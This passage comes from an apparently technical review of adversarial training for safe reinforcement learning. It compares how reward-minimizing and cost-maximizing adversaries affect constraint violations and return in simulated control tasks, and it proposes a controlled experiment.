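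| Ant-Run | 498 (180 lost) | 548 (53 lost) |
| Ant-Circle | 68 (90 lost) | 86 (50 lost) |

Agents from cost-targeted training lost less return on every task, although the adversary in their training targeted cost rather than return. On the two Ant tasks, they earned more than undefended agents under the attack. The attack never raised their average cost above 0.4. The losses imply undisturbed returns that differ from the main results by up to about 30, so small differences in the table mean little. On Ant-Run, however, the two losses differ by 127.

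This may be because both attacks give the agent false observations. An agent that learns to respond less to small changes in its sensor readings becomes harder to mislead, whatever the attacker's goal. Training against an adversary that applies forces may not carry over in the same way.

### Training against forces

In their tests of the dually robust actor-critic, Li and colleagues used forces and other disturbances to the controls. There were three tasks:

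- **Cart and pole.** The agent pushes a cart to a target while keeping the pole within 0.2 of vertical. The adversary can push the cart half as hard as the agent.
- **Racing car.** The agent follows the edge of a track quickly and must stay between two boundaries. The adversary's inputs can be a quarter as large as the agent's.
- **Two-legged walker.** The agent walks as far as it can with little effort, and must keep its torso upright and within a range of heights. The adversary pushes the torso and both feet.

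The experiments used agents trained from five random seeds and tested each method without disturbances, under an adversary that lowers the safety value, and under one that lowers return. Violations did not end training episodes, so agents could not learn to avoid them merely to keep earning reward.

One method trained its agents only against the adversary that lowers the safety value, leaving out the one that lowers return. The agents stayed safe in all three settings, so the protection carried over to the return-lowering adversary, which they had never trained against. The complete method, which trains against both, was equally safe and earned considerably higher returns.

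Two other methods trained agents with a constraint but no adversary. These agents were safe when undisturbed but became less safe under adversarial disturbances. The return-lowering adversary was among those causing violations, unlike the minimum-reward attack in the observation tests. The tasks may explain this difference, because a push that throws a car off its track or tips a walker's torso can both lower return and break the constraint.

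The test adversaries all came from training the dually robust actor-critic, so an agent that stayed safe against them, including one trained with the complete method, might still fail against a new adversary trained to attack it.

The experiment also doesn't test whether training against an adversary that lowers reward protects against one that raises cost, because the only agent trained against the first kind had a safety bonus instead of a constraint. A fair comparison would give this agent the same safety value and Lagrange multiplier as the others and change only the adversary.

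Ganguly and colleagues left a similar gap when they tested RHC-UCRL, the algorithm with a fixed penalty above the limit. They compared it with RH-UCRL, an earlier algorithm that trains against a reward-minimizing adversary and has no constraint.

In the first task, the agent balances a pole on a cart while the adversary alters the speeds of both. The cost is the cart's distance from the centre, and the total cost must stay below 30. RHC-UCRL kept the total below this limit and approached the maximum return of 500 after about 4,000 episodes. RH-UCRL had a slightly lower return, and its total cost stayed above the limit from about episode 1,000.

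In the second task, the agent keeps a pendulum upright while the adversary alters its angle and speed, and each step with the pendulum below a height of 0.7 incurs a cost of 1. RHC-UCRL stayed within the cost limit, while RH-UCRL earned more reward but remained unsafe. The result is a little surprising because both the reward and the cost should favour an upright pendulum.

Training for robust return didn't make the agent satisfy a constraint it wasn't penalized for violating. But the comparison can't isolate the adversary's effect, because RHC-UCRL changes both the agent's and the adversary's objectives. An agent with RHC-UCRL's penalty but a purely reward-minimizing adversary might have satisfied the constraint in both tasks, or it might have failed like the car that learned to command 1.2.

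### The price of cost-targeted training

Training that protects against violations usually lowers return. On Car-Circle, cost-targeted training lowered undisturbed return by 40%, from 447 to 270. Across Liu and colleagues' six tasks, the loss ranged from 10% on Car-Run to 56% on Drone-Circle.

Some loss of reward is unavoidable when unsafe behaviour earns more. The car with a speed limit must give up 20 of its 100 units of undisturbed return to stay safe under a push of 0.2, and it would have to give up more under a larger budget. A designer who sets the budget higher than real disturbances require therefore sacrifices return for protection that the agent never uses.

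But the learning algorithm also affects the price. Liu and colleagues repeated two tasks with FOCOPS, another constrained learning algorithm. The Car-Circle results were:

| Training with FOCOPS | Undisturbed return | Cost, cost-maximizing attack | Cost, reward-maximizing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 304 | 31.3 | 48.9 |
| Cost-maximizing adversary | 269 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Reward-maximizing adversary | 306 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

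Agents trained with the reward-maximizing adversary became much safer without losing any return. Their return was also 36 higher than that of the PPO-Lagrangian agents from cost-targeted training, with the same disturbance budget. About a fifth of the drop in return from 447 to 270 was therefore probably avoidable.

The FOCOPS results are also evidence against a simpler explanation, that adversarial training works only by making the agent do less. Agents trained with no adversary and agents trained against the reward-maximizing attack had almost the same undisturbed return, but very different costs under attack. Training against the adversary must have changed how the agents responded to false observations, not just how fast they drove. These results come from one task and one algorithm, so caution may explain more of the improvement elsewhere.

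In Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, agents trained against both adversaries earned more reward than constrained agents trained without an adversary, even when nothing disturbed them. The effect of adversarial training on reward in undisturbed conditions therefore depends on the task and on the method it replaces.

The best evidence about changes in the environment comes from *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* by Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), who trained agents on five tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking and running with a two-legged and a four-legged robot. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 and a cost of 0 or 1 per step, and the cost limit was 100. They trained each method for a million steps from each of five random seeds, then tested the agents without an adversary in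 environments whose physical settings differed from those in training.

Every method used the same constrained learning algorithm, which makes the comparison cleaner than most. Adversarial training used the probabilistic action disturbance of Tessler and colleagues, but with an adversary trained to maximize cost. By default, the adversary replaced the agent's action 10% of the time. The table gives the share of tests in which the agent met its cost limit, along with return and cost relative to ordinary constrained training.

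| Training | Tests within the limit | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cost-maximizing adversary, 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Cost-maximizing adversary, 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Altered transitions in critic training | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |

Training against the stronger adversary produced the safest agents but lowered their return by 5%. Halving how often the adversary intervened restored the return but made the agents less safe. The agents trained against altered actions were also protected in altered environments, which the adversary had never used. They were robustly safe on the two tasks with the four-legged robot, but the method in the last row met the limit more often on the other three.

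In that method, which Queeney and colleagues developed, the agent collects undisturbed experience, and two networks then alter the recorded next states by about 2% on average. One network is trained to make changes that lower predicted return, and the other to make changes that raise predicted cost. The learning algorithm uses each set of altered states only to train the corresponding critic, so neither network disturbs the agent itself.

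This also avoids the violations that adversarial training causes while the agent is learning. On the four-legged robot, the agents that trained against the adversary had almost no cost after training but the highest cost of any method during it. These violations hardly matter in a simulator, but on a real robot the adversary could damage the machine or injure someone before the agent learns to resist it.

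Queeney and colleagues found that training against an adversary that targets cost is much better than training without an adversary. They didn't train an agent against an action adversary that minimizes reward, so their results can't show how much of the benefit comes from targeting cost.

### A cleaner test

This question is harder to answer for newer methods that change several things at once. Xu and colleagues report that their method, TCRL, reduced cost by a factor of up to 190.77 under disturbances that build up over time, and increased return by a factor of up to 1.34. But TCRL adds two constraints on reward to its worst-case cost critic, one to weaken the correlation between successive rewards and one to keep rewards unpredictable to an attacker. Without further tests, we can't credit the improvement to the cost critic alone. A ratio of 190 can also exaggerate the practical benefit.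 Lowering an average cost from 19 to 0.1 gives that ratio, but if the limit is 5, lowering it to 1 would also satisfy the constraint.

A cleaner test would use one constrained learning algorithm and change only the adversary's objective:

1. Train separate groups of agents with no adversary, with random disturbances, and with adversaries that minimize reward, maximize cost, minimize the safety margin and maximize reward.
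2. Give every adversary the same disturbance channel, budget, information and amount of training, and give every agent the same amount of experience.
3. Freeze each finished agent and train new adversaries of every kind against it, several times each, because a single search may fail.
4. Report return and cost for every combination of training and test adversary, along with results without a disturbance.

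The tasks should include some violations that raise reward, some that lower it and some that barely change it. If the car and lane examples generalize, reward-minimizing training should make agents less safe in the first case, protect them in the second and have little effect in the third. A study that averaged over all three could find no difference between the adversaries even if each had a large effect.

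The test also needs a control group to check whether adversarial training does more than make agents cautious. In the car example, a designer could get the safe command of 0.8 without an adversary by lowering the speed limit to 0.8 during training. The control agents should therefore train without an adversary but under a stricter limit, chosen so that their undisturbed return matches that of the adversarially trained agents. If both groups were equally safe, the adversary's only benefit would be an estimate of how strict the limit should be. That estimate can still be valuable, since designers seldom know in advance how large a safety margin an agent needs.

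Researchers should test force disturbances in a separate set of runs. They could then run simpler tests on hardware by training the adversaries in simulation and replaying their strongest disturbances on the robot, scaled down.

A small version of this test would be practical. Liu and colleagues needed about four hours on four processors to train one Car-Run agent, compared with seven days for Ant-Circle. Six kinds of training with five seeds each would therefore take roughly 120 hours on Car-Run, not counting the time to train new attackers.

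An even smaller step would be to add the minimum-reward attack to training on Car-Run, where it seems to slow the car much as a headwind would. If the speed-limit example applies, an agent trained against this attack will learn to compensate by driving faster and will exceed its speed limit when the attack stops.
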